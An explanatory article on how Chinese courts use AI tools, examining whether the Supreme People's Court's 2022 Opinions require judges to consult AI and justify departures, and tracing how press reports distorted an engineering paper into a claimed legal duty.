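# Judicial AI in China: the Supreme People's Court's rules on consulting it and explaining disagreement

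## How do Chinese courts decide cases, and what is a smart court?

Courts in China use software to find earlier decisions, compare draft judgments with them and write parts of new judgments. Since July 2022, press reports have said that judges must consult an AI system before they decide a case and must explain in writing if they reject its advice. The Decoder reported this based on a South China Morning Post story. The main national document on the subject, the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (December 2022), contains no such duty. Under the *Opinions*, AI output is reference material that users may decline. Other rules, and the software in some courts, come close to imposing parts of the reported duty. How close depends on who in a Chinese court can direct a judge, and by what kind of document.

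### Who decides a case

The National People's Congress' *Organic Law of People's Courts of the People's Republic of China* (2018) divides ordinary courts into four levels: primary courts in counties and city districts, intermediate courts, a high court for each province, and the Supreme People's Court (SPC). There are also maritime, intellectual property, financial and military courts. A losing party can normally appeal once, to the court above. China Daily's *What are adjudication hierarchy system and adjudicative work principles* (2017) calls this system "two instances at four levels".

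A single judge or a collegial panel hears each case. A panel has an odd number of members, at least three, and may include lay assessors as well as judges. It decides by majority, and minority views are entered in the record of the deliberation. The judges are responsible for the findings of fact and the application of law.

People who did not hear a case can still have a say in it. The court president supervises the judicial work of the whole court, and chief judges head its specialised divisions. The Organic Law does not specify how far either may intervene in a case that other judges are hearing. It also requires judges to record and report any interference by officials or court colleagues, so a division head's question about a draft could be seen as either supervision or interference. The Jamestown Foundation describes a court in Yibin, Sichuan, where many judges resisted supervision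 in the name of independent trial, while senior officials worried that their oversight would look like illegitimate interference. The court responded with a supervision mechanism on a digital platform. Such a platform may appeal to courts partly because it gives managers a routine, recorded way to raise questions.

Judges can also take a hard case to a professional judges' meeting, where judges of the court discuss a point of law and advise the panel. The Organic Law does not mention these meetings. In *The “Soft Law” of the Supreme People’s Court* (Supreme People's Court Monitor, 2020), Susan Finder, who has observed the SPC for some thirty years, traces the published summaries of these meetings to recent judicial reforms.

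The adjudication committee, made up of the court's president, vice-presidents and senior judges, decides how the law applies in major, difficult or complicated cases. The panel must carry out the committee's decision, although committee members need not have heard the case. According to China Justice Observer's *China's Judicial Reform Reshaping the Adjudication Committee*, the SPC reduced the committee's role in 2015, found after three years that the quality of judges' work had suffered, and strengthened the committee's supervision in 2018. Since then, panels have had to submit cases that may produce a new standard of decision or change an existing one. A panel that wants to depart from settled practice may therefore have to submit the case to the committee, whether or not software is involved.

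The Communist Party has authority over the whole court system. The Organic Law guarantees the courts' independence from interference by "administrative organs, societies and individuals", a list that omits the Party. People's congresses elect court presidents, and their standing committees appoint the other judges. Finder argues in *Decoding the Supreme People’s Court’s Services and Safeguards Opinions* that turning Party policy into guidance for lower courts is becoming the SPC's most important function under Xi Jinping.

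### What binds a judge

The SPC issues documents that differ widely in legal force, and their English names can be misleading. Judicial interpretations rank highest. The SPC writes them to settle how a law applies in trials, and its adjudication committee must approve each one. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on Judicial Interpretation Work* (2021) lists five forms they may take: interpretations, provisions, rules, replies and decisions. Judicial interpretations have legal effect, and a court that bases a judgment on one must cite it.

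An "opinion" (意见) here is a policy document, not a judge's reasons in a case. Courts cannot cite one as the basis of a judgment, but Finder wrote in *Supreme People's Court and its normative documents* (2015) that judgments should be consistent with such documents. China Justice Observer's *Knowing Judicial Documents in China* (2020) calls them highly persuasive though not binding. Finder's understanding is that judges cite the more rule-like ones in their trial reports but not in the judgment. She also suspects that some matter more to court leaders than to ordinary judges.

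In September 2026 the SPC issued an opinion on lawsuits about AI, a separate subject from judges' own use of it. Finder explains in Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People’s Court’s AI Policy Document* that the SPC thought an opinion more suitable than an interpretation, partly because interpretations take a long time to draft and should last for years.

The 2022 document on judicial AI (hereafter the 2022 Opinions) has the same low legal rank. Even if it had ordered judges to consult AI, a judge's failure to do so would have given the losing party little basis for an appeal. Judges' freedom to decline AI assistance is likewise only SPC policy, so a judge whose own court insists on the software cannot cite a statute to refuse it.

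Internal working rules cover matters such as court procedure, training and the running of committees. Lower courts also issue their own documents to supplement SPC policy. A working rule is closer in force to an employer's instruction than to a law, so a judge who ignores one is more likely to be challenged by court managers than by an appeal court. A document's title doesn't reliably show whether it is a judicial interpretation, because "Rules" is one of the five forms of interpretation but the SPC has also used the word for procedural rules that it did not issue as an interpretation.

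China has no general doctrine of binding precedent, but the SPC formally selects some decisions as guiding cases, which lower courts should refer to in similar cases. Its divisions also publish many other cases, which judges may follow but generally may not cite. Finder calls these "soft precedents".

### Why the SPC wants like cases decided alike

The plainest reason for consistency is that two people who did the same thing should not receive different sentences because they stood trial in different counties. Finder describes inconsistency as an ongoing issue in Chinese courts, including the SPC. Supreme People's Court Monitor reports on a procedure for bringing conflicts between the SPC's own judgments to its adjudication committee. More consistent decisions would also let parties judge their chances before they sue.

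Workload is another reason for judges to consult similar cases. Courts must handle millions of cases a year, and a judge who can see how others resolved similar disputes should need less time to decide a case. The 2022 Opinions set targets of noticeably reducing judges' administrative work by 2025 and greatly reducing it by 2030.

The 2022 Opinions cover similar-case recommendation and drafting help in an article on handling cases, whose aims include uniform standards of judgment. Deviation warnings are in a separate article on judicial management, alongside automatic inspection for irregular conduct and the prevention of corruption risk. Under this arrangement, a deviating judgment is a possible sign of misconduct as well as error.

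Critics also see distrust of judges' discretion as a motive. Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, argues from fieldwork and documents that the Party has long regarded judges' freedom to interpret the law as a political risk, even in routine cases. Luo quotes a provincial high court on moving "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". The piece is a short summary and does not give the number of courts or judges studied. Firmer evidence comes from the SPC's plan for court technology in 2019–2023. Papagianneas (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Smart courts, smart justice*, reads the plan as implying that the end goal is a "digital big-data iron cage" around adjudicators. The official aims and the critics' account are compatible, because a tool that makes sentences more equal also makes unusual ones easier to spot. Its effect on judges depends on how managers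 respond to those sentences.

### From local databases to the smart court

The earliest tools were local; in 2006 a district court in Zibo, Shandong, introduced sentencing software that it had developed with a technology company, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025). The national programme began with the SPC's plan for 2013–2017. According to Papagianneas, its first products were three public websites that broadcast trials, tracked the progress of cases and published judgments. The judgments site held over 137 million decisions by November 2022, although the SPC had begun to scale back access in 2021. Such collections gave developers the data for software that could calculate what courts usually do.

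Local courts meanwhile built systems to suit their own needs. The SPC chose the high courts of Jilin and Zhejiang to pilot "e-courts". Jilin moved as much existing work online as possible, for all its courts and every stage of a case. Zhejiang worked with the e-commerce company Alibaba on a system for disputes over purchases on Alibaba's shopping sites.

The first large national system for judges, Faxin, launched in 2016. It is a platform of laws and cases that the SPC directed all courts to use. "Smart court" became an official term at about the same time. In 2017 the SPC defined a smart court as one that handles all its business online, discloses the whole process as the law allows and provides "all-round intelligent services". Local projects continued alongside the national system. In Shanghai, the high court and iFlytek, a voice-recognition company, developed the 206 System to check evidence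 in criminal cases.

In its 2019–2023 plan, the SPC complained of a gap between planning and implementation, and of courts that built systems but made little use of them. National rules on online litigation, online mediation and the running of court systems followed in 2021 and 2022, before the 2022 Opinions.

In July 2022 Xu Jianfeng, director of the SPC's information centre, said that the smart court system "now connects to the desk of every working judge" (quoted by Chen in *China’s court AI reaches every corner of justice system*). Being connected to the system does not mean that judges must use what it provides. In September 2025 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice noted that courts across the country still did not have equivalent equipment, so what a judge in Jiangsu sees on screen is weak evidence of what a judge in another province sees.

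### Three tools

Press accounts use "the AI" to refer to several kinds of software. One kind, similar-case search, helps a judge find earlier decisions that resemble the pending case in facts, disputed points and law. The judge may type in search terms, or the system may select cases automatically. Faxin's later version extracts the legal relations, facts and disputes from the electronic file, builds a profile of the case, and displays the relevant legal provisions and matching cases, ranked by authority with guiding cases first. Inner Mongolia's high court uses a version that reportedly draws on over 120 million judgments.

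The Jiangsu high court's platform issues deviation warnings. It predicts a sentence from the case file, compares it with the actual sentence and calculates a ratio of deviation. If the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold, the platform alerts the judge. Unlike a search, which leaves the judge to decide what the earlier cases imply, the alert marks a particular outcome as unusual.

A judge who uses a drafting assistant starts from machine-written text, which may be a routine notice or an entire judgment. Shenzhen introduced an AI-assisted system in 2023 that covers filing, document review, hearings and drafting, and China Daily (2025) reports that it cut the time needed to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. The Oxford institute reports that written judgments in Hainan take 70 per cent less time. Neither figure shows how much of the machine's text judges change.

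The confusion in the press is understandable because one platform can combine several functions. Jiangsu's platform issues warnings, but it also offers similar cases, legal references, sentencing help and error correction. A duty that applies to one function does not extend to the others, though Luo may be right to treat search, alerts and drafting as parts of a single drive towards conformity.

### Review, override and automation bias

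Chinese policy keeps the judge in charge of each of these tools through human-in-the-loop review, which means that a machine's output takes effect only after a person has examined and accepted it. For example, when judges in Shanghai, Hainan and Guangzhou use sentencing software in a drunk-driving case, they select factors such as the blood alcohol level and the damage, and the program displays the average sentence in past cases that it counts as similar. The judge is free to disregard that figure. A decision to depart from a machine's recommendation is called an override.

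Review protects the defendant only if the judge checks the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output without enough checking. For example, a judge might adopt the average sentence from past cases without asking whether those cases involved an injured passenger. An observer cannot tell this from considered agreement, because both lead to the same sentence. An override is visible, and a court can demand reasons for it. If judges must explain why they disagree with a recommendation but not why they agree, they have a one-sided duty to explain, which makes overriding more work than agreeing.

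## Did the Supreme People's Court order judges to consult AI and explain disagreement?

In July 2022, the press reported that the SPC required judges to explain themselves when they disagreed with the AI, but not when they agreed. Neither the 2022 Opinions nor the engineering paper that prompted the first newspaper report contains such a rule. Under the Opinions, a judge can decline to use the software, but a court manager can still receive its results about that judge's cases.

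### Article 5 in Chinese and in English

The Supreme People's Court dated the Opinions 8 December 2022 and put them on its website the next day. Of the twenty articles, article 5 bears most directly on whether judges must use AI. Under the Chinese text, AI has a supporting role in trial work and must not replace the judge in deciding cases, whatever level the technology reaches (无论技术发展到何种水平). Because of that last phrase, an improvement in the software's accuracy would not justify lifting the ban.

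Article 5 also limits how courts may use AI output. In the Chinese text, AI results "may only" (仅可) serve as a reference for trial work or for the supervision and management of trials. A judge may therefore consult the output but has no duty to, and may not treat it as more than a reference. The Supreme People's Court's own English version has "shall be for supplemental references only", and an English reader could take "shall" as an instruction to consult the results.

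The English is also vaguer than the Chinese about who decides. It gives judicial power to "adjudicative authorities", which might mean the court as an institution. The Chinese term (审判组织) refers to the single judge, panel or adjudication committee that formally decides a case. Whoever decides is ultimately responsible. Article 5 therefore protects the judge's decision from the software, but not from committee members who never heard the case.

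Its last sentence is the hardest to reconcile with the press reports. It gives all kinds of users (各类用户) the right to choose whether to use the assistance that judicial AI provides and to leave the interaction at any time. The SPC attaches no conditions to these rights, such as giving a reason, asking permission or showing that the output was wrong.

The term "users" also appears in article 4, where it covers the people the courts' online services are supposed to reach, including those in difficulty, so litigants can presumably decline AI assistance too. But nothing in article 5 excludes judges, and it would be odd to put a right that only litigants had under a principle headed "assisting adjudication".

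The Opinions provide no mechanism for enforcing the right. They name no one a judge can complain to if the court insists on the software, and they do not forbid courts from setting targets for its use. A division head who told judges to run every draft through the program would violate the text of article 5, but it isn't clear who would stop the practice.

### Transparency, assistance and ethics review

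The duties to explain in Article 6 apply to the software. "Relevant responsible entities" (相关责任主体), whom the SPC does not identify, must be able to examine its data management, its handling of legal language and the logic behind its suggestions for a judgment in ways that are explainable, testable and verifiable. When a court puts a product into use, the product must come with an easily understood explanation of its functions, performance and limits. Neither the judge nor the defendant has an express right to learn why the system made a particular recommendation in their case.

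The SPC also wants the process and results of using AI to be traceable (可追溯), which is sensible because it helps people find out later what went wrong. But a court that logs AI recommendations for this purpose will also have the records needed to list the judges who departed from them. The Opinions do not discuss this side effect.

Article 8 covers assistance throughout a case, including help with evidence, sending judges laws and similar cases, and drafting and checking documents. Two phrases that could sound like compulsory use describe where the tools should be available. "Whole process" (全流程) refers to the stages of a case, and "all causes of action" (全案由) refers to the legal categories into which courts sort cases, such as loan disputes and divorces. Software can cover every category without judges being required to use it in every case.

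However, the system "pushes" (推送) similar cases and laws, so a judge may see suggestions without having asked for any. The judge can exercise the right to leave the interaction by closing a window or ignoring a list, but may already have read, for example, that most courts gave two years for a similar offence.

Article 10 promotes deviation warnings, but the English translation is loose and could mislead. "Warning deviation of adjudicative criteria" sounds like a check on whether legal standards are drifting. The Chinese (案件裁判偏离度预警) refers to a warning about how far the judgment in a case deviates, so in practice the warning is about the work of one judge or panel.

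Under article 20, courts are to guard against risks from AI through mechanisms such as a judicial AI ethics committee, using ethics reviews, compliance reviews and security assessments. The SPC does not specify who sits on such a committee, what it can forbid, or whether a court needs its approval before using deviation warnings. The English version refers to "cybersecurity risks", but the Chinese term (安全风险) is broad enough to include safety in general. A committee could therefore rely on the Chinese text to ask whether a tool puts improper pressure on judges, whereas the English would probably lead it to focus on data leaks.

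### What the Opinions leave out

The SPC rarely used "must" or "shall" in this document. "Must" (必须) appears once, in article 3, which requires judicial AI products to comply with the law in their development, deployment and operation. "Shall" (应当), the usual legal term, also appears once, in article 6's requirement to describe a product's functions and limits. Both duties concern products. The document contains more prohibitions, on things such as unlawful AI, harm to national security and the replacement of judges, but none bars a judge from disagreeing with an AI recommendation or from never asking for one.

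The English translation makes articles 8 and 10 sound mandatory, because both say "People's courts shall support the development of AI applications". The Chinese sentences have no "shall" and no stated subject; they begin with the verb "support" (支持). Even the English wording would only require courts to support the development of AI tools.

Reports on the Opinions sometimes confused building a system with using it. Cao (2022), in *Chinese courts must implement AI system by 2025*, correctly reported in China Daily that courts were required to develop a system. But in 2025 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice said the SPC had declared that every court would be using AI tools by the end of that year. Article 2 is softer than that, with the goal of having a "relatively complete" system of applications "basically" in place by 2025 and a system whose rules and uses could serve as a model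 by 2030. A court could meet both goals even if some of its judges never used the system.

No article calls for judges to give reasons when they reject a recommendation. Article 7 comes closest to providing for sanctions, as it calls for mechanisms to control risk, respond to emergencies and investigate responsibility (责任查究). But these mechanisms deal with ethical risks from the use of AI, and a judge who doesn't use the software is hardly creating one. Article 18 promotes use by calling on courts to invest in publicity and training and to "guide" their staff to take a full part. Guidance from the court president may feel like something stronger to a junior judge, but it is not a rule with a penalty.

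This settles only what the Opinions require. An individual court could have stricter rules, and the SPC's rules on similar-case search do oblige judges to look for earlier decisions in some kinds of case. The Opinions also make it unlikely that the SPC ordered universal AI consultation before July 2022 and dropped the order by December. They neither repeal nor mention an earlier duty, although their preamble names the national plans on which the SPC relied. It would be strange for the SPC to reverse a rule affecting every judge in the country without announcing it, and the simpler explanation is that it never issued such an order.

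### A judge may decline, but a supervisor still gets the output

Article 5 permits the use of AI results as a reference for supervising trials as well as conducting them, and Article 10 promotes a tool for such supervision. Together, the two articles leave a gap in the right to decline AI assistance.

Suppose a judge in a theft case closes the sentencing suggestion without reading it and drafts a sentence of fourteen months. Other software compares the draft with earlier theft cases and alerts the division head that the sentence is well below the usual range. The judge has fully exercised the right in article 5, but the division head still has an AI assessment of the judge's work.

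The right to leave the interaction "at any time" probably does not let a judge opt out of this comparison, though a judge could find some support for doing so in article 5, which applies to AI products and services in general. Article 10 is headed "strengthen AI-assisted judicial management" (加强人工智能辅助司法管理), so the assistance goes to managers. The division head is therefore the user and decides whether to receive it, and the judge is not interacting with the AI. Letting every judge veto the comparison would also defeat article 10, which the SPC can hardly have intended in the same document.

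Article 5 does give the judge some protection by limiting the manager. Its "may only serve as a reference" wording applies to supervision just as it does to trials. A manager can therefore treat an alert as a reason to open the file, but should not treat it as proof that the sentence is wrong, still less as proof of a bribe.

The Opinions do not cover the steps a manager might take between opening the file and overruling the judge, such as asking for a written explanation, sending the case to a professional judges' meeting, or holding up the judgment until satisfied. If managers routinely asked for written explanations after an alert, judges would face something close to the duty described in the press reports, except that it would also apply to judges who had never consulted the AI.

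### The newspaper report and the paper behind it

Chen's story in the South China Morning Post appeared online on 13 July 2022 and in print the next day, almost five months before the SPC issued the Opinions, so it was not reporting on them. The story was prompted by an article that Xu Jianfeng of the SPC's information centre and five co-authors had just published in *Strategic Study of CAE*, a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

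*A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) is an engineering paper, mainly about how to connect tens of thousands of information systems that belong to different courts. Financial rules require the SPC and local courts to spend their system budgets separately, so each court builds, runs and manages its own software. Xu, Sun and colleagues call these systems autonomous. A local system must first serve the court that built it and the courts below, and it supplies information to higher courts only as far as it can. The paper describes no single AI that every judge in China consults, and such an AI would be difficult to reconcile with this arrangement.

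According to the short part about judges' work, the case-handling system can process the electronic file and then catalogue documents, recommend legal provisions and similar cases, help to generate legal documents and correct errors in judicial documents. Speech recognition produces transcripts of hearings. The text presents all of this as assistance that reduces routine work, and does not mention a duty to consult the system or to explain a departure from its recommendations. Xu and colleagues' Chinese text has the same list and mentions neither duty. It says only that the system "can" (可) assist judges.

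The authors do not mention an SPC order requiring all judges to consult AI in two passages where they would naturally have cited one if it had existed. In the first, they argue that getting people to use an information system is harder than building it, and they credit the smart court's success to "strong popularization and promotion". In the second, they name the rules that formalized the SPC's new working methods. These rules cover online litigation, online mediation and the online operation of courts.

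The paper does describe softer pressure to use the software. It reports monthly monitoring of court systems against 65 categories of indicator, some of which count users. Since 2017 the SPC has also scored progress in building smart courts. The national score rose from 72 that year to 88 in 2020, then fell to 84 in 2021 after the SPC raised its standards. A court president who wants a good score has a reason to want judges to use the software. But the published scores are for levels of court, and the paper describes no scoring of individual judges.

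The newspaper's other claims give some idea of how closely it followed the paper.

| Subject | Xu and colleagues | Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' work | Clerical work fell by more than 30% | Average workload fell by over a third |
| Time saved for the public, 2019–2021 | 200,000 person-years | 1.7 billion working hours |
| Money saved, 2019–2021 | 302.4 billion yuan | More than 300 billion yuan |
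| Errors | Software corrects errors in judicial documents | Software alters perceived human errors in a verdict |
| Reach | Systems are accessible on every judge's desktop | AI has a role in every verdict |

Only the sum of money is reproduced accurately. "More than 30%" is not quite "over a third", and the larger error is about which work was reduced. The Chinese phrase (法官案头事务性工作) refers to a judge's routine paperwork, which is only part of the job. A judge whose paperwork shrank by 30% might still spend as long as before on hearings and on thinking about the outcome.

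The newspaper seems to have got its 1.7 billion hours by multiplying 200,000 person-years by the 8,760 hours in a calendar year, which gives about 1.75 billion. If so, the total includes hours when people aren't working. At 2,000 working hours a year, it would be about 400 million. The 200,000 person-years figure is not very reliable either, because Xu and colleagues do not explain how they measured any of these savings, and they were assessing a project that Xu's own office helped to run.

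The difference in how the two texts describe errors matters more for the present question. The paper refers to correcting a judicial "document" (文书), which might mean fixing a wrong date or a misquoted statute. The newspaper refers to altering errors in a verdict, which suggests that the machine changes who wins. The paper does not specify the kinds of error, so the stronger reading cannot be ruled out. In each of these places, the newspaper's version gives the software more power over the judge than the paper does. A sentence saying that judges must consult AI would fit the same pattern.

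The claim may also have come from somewhere else. According to The Decoder, the newspaper story drew on Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing who had just published an article on the threat to judicial discretion, and Sun Yubao, a judge in Yangzhou, Jiangsu, who thought people expected too much of AI. The story also reported a worry that judges would follow the system's advice to avoid having to challenge it, even where it had picked unsuitable cases or laws. That worry makes most sense if challenging the system takes some effort. One of these critics could have been describing a local practice or the existing search rules, which the newspaper then generalised to every case. This is a guess, but it would explain how a claim that isn't in the paper ended up in a report about it.

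### How the claim became a law

Other outlets picked up the sentence within hours and changed it. The Daily Mail's *China uses AI to 'improve' courts* (2022) appeared on 13 July, the same day as the online original. It says judges must consult the AI "by law" and attributes this to the SPC itself, in "an update on the system published this week". The update seems to have been the engineering paper, which was an article by an official and his co-authors rather than a court announcement. The paper described a working practice, not a statute.

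Science Times' *China Uses Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Run Courts, Supreme Justices* (2022) appeared a day later and credited the Daily Mail. It reported that the SPC "stated" that judges must "formally" consult the AI. It also said that lawyers must justify departing from the AI's advice, which makes little sense because lawyers do not decide cases. Copying errors also affected the account of the savings. Chen had compared the 300 billion yuan saved with about half of one year's lawyers' fees in China, but Science Times equated it with all of the country's legal expenses for the year.

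The EurAsian Times said the system was "consulted by every judge on every case, as mandated by the supreme court", and dated the engineering paper to 12 June, a month too early. On 18 July, ADN America's *China using AI to 'improve' courts, flag 'perceived human errors'* (2022) reported, again citing the Daily Mail, that the SPC had announced the legal duty that week. The Decoder went furthest on one point, reporting that judges now had to *follow* the AI's advice unless they justified themselves in writing. Such a rule would create a presumption in the AI's favour, whereas a judge who only has to consult a recommendation may give it no weight.

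These outlets disagreed about where the explanation goes. According to the Daily Mail's headline, judges had to submit it "to the MACHINE", and the EurAsian Times added that this was for records and auditing. The Decoder reported that it went into the case documents. This would be a basic point in a real rule, because an explanation in the case file might reach an appeal court, and perhaps the parties, while one typed into a management system might reach only the judge's superiors. None of the outlets gives the rule's title, number or date, any of which would have let a reader look it up.

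By 3 August the claim had reached a legal newspaper in the United States. *Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Karnow, 2022), a satire by a retired judge in the Daily Journal, opens with the Science Times passage and then has the Chinese system address Americans. The fictional machine assures them that human judges can always reject its recommendations, so long as they write an explanation and find the time to contradict the wisdom of the masses. It adds that it takes an interest in judging the judges. The satire is quite acute about how a duty to explain could influence people, but it adds no evidence for the claim because it relies on Science Times, which relies on the Daily Mail. The number of articles that repeat the claim is a poor guide to its truth, since none of them cites a source beyond the original newspaper story and the paper it described.

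### A commentary that came closer

One version deserves more weight because a lawyer wrote it after the Opinions came out, in a piece about them. In December 2022 CGTN, the international channel of China's state broadcaster, published *Integrating artificial intelligence in the justice system*, an opinion piece by Svetlicinii, a law professor at the University of Macau. He wrote that AI can check a draft judgment against earlier decisions and flag any inconsistency, and that such a warning would oblige the judge to explain the difference.

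This duty is narrower than the one in the July reports. It arises when a draft differs from earlier cases and triggers an alert. A judge whose draft matched earlier cases would not have to explain anything, even if they had ignored the AI throughout.

The Opinions do not support even the narrower version. Article 10 provides for the warning but contains nothing about what the judge must do next. The duty to explain in article 6 applies to the software. Article 5 makes the warning a reference for supervisors, which might imply that a supervisor can ask questions, but not that the warning itself obliges the judge to answer. Svetlicinii also wrote that courts would put the systems into full use by 2030, which goes a little beyond article 2. His account of AI's auxiliary role and the judge's personal accountability matches the text.

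The structure of his piece suggests that Svetlicinii derived the extra duty by reading the Opinions together with the rules on similar-case search, and perhaps with what he knew of software in particular courts. Before discussing the software, he describes how the SPC abolished the old requirement that a judge's superior endorse each judgment, and made judges personally accountable. The SPC then had to keep similar cases consistent, so it advised courts to require judges to check earlier ones. He introduces the AI tools after this with the word "accordingly".

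His sentence is therefore poor evidence of what the Opinions say, but somewhat better evidence of what courts do. A legal academic writing for a Chinese state outlet had no obvious motive to make the system sound oppressive, and he evidently saw nothing controversial in requiring judges to explain themselves after a warning. If he was describing what some courts do, the July reports may have turned a requirement to explain after an alert into a national duty to consult AI on every case.

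### The official position in 2025 and 2026

Senior figures at the SPC have since repeated the substance of article 5. In September 2025 Liu Guixiang, a judge of the court, said that courts were actively adopting AI but that its role was to assist judges. In *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*, Yoo (2025) reports that Liu also warned of bias, lack of transparency and leaks of private information, and insisted that final decisions rest with humans. This warning from inside the court is useful because Xu and colleagues had written almost entirely about benefits.

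According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), the SPC's president, Zhang Jun, told the National People's Congress on 9 March 2026 that the development of AI-assisted trial systems must proceed steadily and prudently, that the technology must keep an assisting role, and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. A work report to the legislature carries more political weight than a conference speech, but it creates no new rule that judges can invoke. Zhang's statement on responsibility means that the decision belongs to judges and that they cannot blame the software if they accept a bad suggestion.

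In article 16 of the 2022 Opinions, the SPC called for research on large pre-trained language models for judicial use. According to the European Chinese Law Research Hub's *AI for China's Courts* (2026), the SPC now develops and manages the Faxin language model, whose training data include the national judgments website, with almost 160 million decisions, and a database of selected cases that opened in 2024. The SPC therefore supplies AI while also guaranteeing judges the freedom to decline it. The guarantee may still be sincere, but a court president may find it hard to regard the SPC's own product as optional.

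Some Chinese lawyers say the principle needs more detail. According to an AI-generated digest that Caixin attaches to its article, Li Bin, a senior partner at Beijing Hairun Law Firm, wants detailed guidelines on the use of AI in trials and wants judges to read the case materials themselves instead of relying on AI summaries. The SPC's September 2026 opinion on AI lawsuits does not address her proposals.

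## When must a judge search for similar cases and explain a departure from them?

Through a series of documents since 2017, the SPC has required Chinese judges to look for earlier decisions and, in some situations, to explain why they want to depart from them. The documents differ in which judges they bind, which cases they cover and who receives the explanation. Each requires the judge to deal with an earlier decision or the views of other judges. None requires a judge to give reasons for rejecting a result merely because software recommended it, although the judge may have found the earlier decision through software.

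### The SPC's two documents of 2017

Once superiors no longer endorsed each judgment, the SPC turned to case searches to keep decisions consistent. In April 2017 it issued provisional opinions on judicial accountability and the supervision of trials, which introduced what it called a compulsory search and reporting mechanism. Du (2019), in *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases*, reports that judges had to search for similar and related cases before giving judgment. They had to compare the pending case with earlier decisions of their own court and the court above, and with other cases of guiding significance.

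Du mentions no limit on the kinds of case covered and attributes the mechanism to the SPC's confidence in the courts' big data and AI. Du's English-language account therefore linked a compulsory search to AI more than three years before the July 2022 newspaper story. But Du treats AI as a means of finding cases, not as a source of advice that the judge must rebut. Du also writes that the SPC "is considering adopting" the mechanism, so it isn't clear how far courts were already applying it.

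A stricter rule followed at the end of July 2017, in a 73-article implementing opinion for the SPC's own judges. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People’s Court ramps up its judicial responsibility system* (2017), articles 41 to 43 concern the review of earlier cases, and a judge needs leaders' approval for a ruling that would be inconsistent with earlier SPC rulings on the topic. Article 64 lists the cases that judges must submit for approval within the SPC, including conflicts with earlier SPC cases, mass incidents and death penalty review.

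This rule is harsher in one respect than the duty in the press reports, because a judge who needs approval to depart may be refused, while a judge who only has to explain a departure can write the explanation and go ahead. Critics objected that the rule was inconsistent with judicial autonomy. Like the duty in the press reports, it makes extra work only for the judge who disagrees. But it applied only to the judges of one court, and only when they departed from that court's own case law. Supreme People's Court Monitor expected lower courts to issue corresponding documents, so versions of the rule may have spread.

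In practice, judges did not follow the text closely. Yuan (2022), in *How “Case Law” Works in the Chinese Courts*, describes an internship at the SPC's Third Circuit Court, one of its regional branches, from February to August 2018. The implementing opinion had been in force for at least six months, yet Yuan had the impression that no SPC regulation required a search. Some judges and assistants searched anyway. In one complicated retrial case, an assistant's internal report cited high court decisions to support her proposed outcome and rebutted a contrary decision of the First Circuit Court point by point. In 2019 Yuan heard that a vice-president of the Third Circuit was requiring a list of similar cases at the end of every such report.

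Yuan concludes that judges began the practice and leaders later made it a rule. The 2017 documents suggest a more complicated history, in which a written rule existed but at least one branch relied on habit until a manager insisted. This is one intern's view of one branch, but it is a good reason not to assume that any of the later duties describe what judges actually do.

### Reasons in the case system, from 2018

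In December 2018 the SPC issued further opinions on the judicial responsibility system, this time for courts at every level. Article 9 requires courts to set up a compulsory (强制) search mechanism for similar and related cases. The judge in charge of the case (承办法官) has to write a search report only if the parties or judges dispute how the law applies, or if similar cases might end in different judgments. The judge then explains the report to the panel or to the professional judges' meeting. The article does not name any software for the search.

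Under Article 8, a case must go to the professional judges' meeting or the adjudication committee if the judgment may create a new standard or change the standard in effective judgments of the same court or a higher one. Only a panel that rejects the meeting's unanimous or majority view must flag the disagreement in the electronic case-handling system, state its reasons there, and ask the division head and court president to supervise the case. They may then send it to the adjudication committee.

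This is a one-sided duty to explain, with written reasons that the judge enters into a computer system, and it is closer to the July 2022 reports than anything in the 2022 Opinions. Someone who heard that Chinese judges must record their reasons in a computer system when they reject advice could easily have assumed that the advice came from the system, though there is no evidence that the confusion arose this way. The difference matters because the advice comes from other judges, who can be asked what they meant, while the software only stores the reply.

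A case that may conflict with similar ones is also subject to closer supervision. The SPC has identified four types of case for court leaders to watch, and China Daily's *司法责任制 judicial accountability system* lists these cases among them. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor, the SPC's 2015 document gave no details of the four types, and lower courts worked out the scope themselves. Under article 14 of the 2018 opinions, a court president or division head may read the file in such a case, attend the hearing, and demand to see similar judgments or a search report. A leader who disagrees with the proposed outcome can refer the case to the judges' meeting or the committee, but must not order the judges to change their view.

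### Wider duties in Beijing

Some high courts made their own rules. In December 2019, the Beijing High Court issued a document on judges' discretion in civil cases. Wang and Sun (2020), in a commentary for the law firm Han Kun, report that it requires a similar-case search in all "ordinary civil cases" (普通民事案件). They don't define the phrase, which might mean every civil dispute without special features, or only those that a court tries under the ordinary procedure instead of the simplified one. On either reading, Beijing's rule covers far more cases than the national rules of the time.

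The Jiangsu High Court's provisions of 14 July 2020 have a more forceful title, which refers to a "compulsory" report system. But Wang and Sun describe them as fairly general, like the SPC's guidance, and attribute the wider duty only to Beijing. A Beijing judge might therefore have to search for similar cases in a routine loan dispute that a Jiangsu judge could decide without a search. The July 2022 newspaper story reportedly drew on Sun Yubao, a Jiangsu judge who would have known of the province's compulsory reports.

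### The 2020 Guiding Opinions

The main national rule on searching is the SPC's Guiding Opinions on similar-case search, which took effect on 31 July 2020. It is guidance and not a judicial interpretation. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People’s Court’s new guidance on similar case search* lists four situations in which the judge in charge must search:

- someone proposes to submit the case to the professional judges' meeting or the adjudication committee;
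- the rules for deciding the case are unclear, or courts have not settled on one approach;
- a court president or division head requires a search under their supervisory powers;
- other circumstances call for one.

The last item is open-ended, but Supreme People's Court Monitor concludes that judges need to search only where the relevant law is unclear. Wang and Sun agree that courts may skip the search in routine cases with little in dispute. A division head could still ask for searches in cases where the law is clear, so the amount of searching depends partly on local management.

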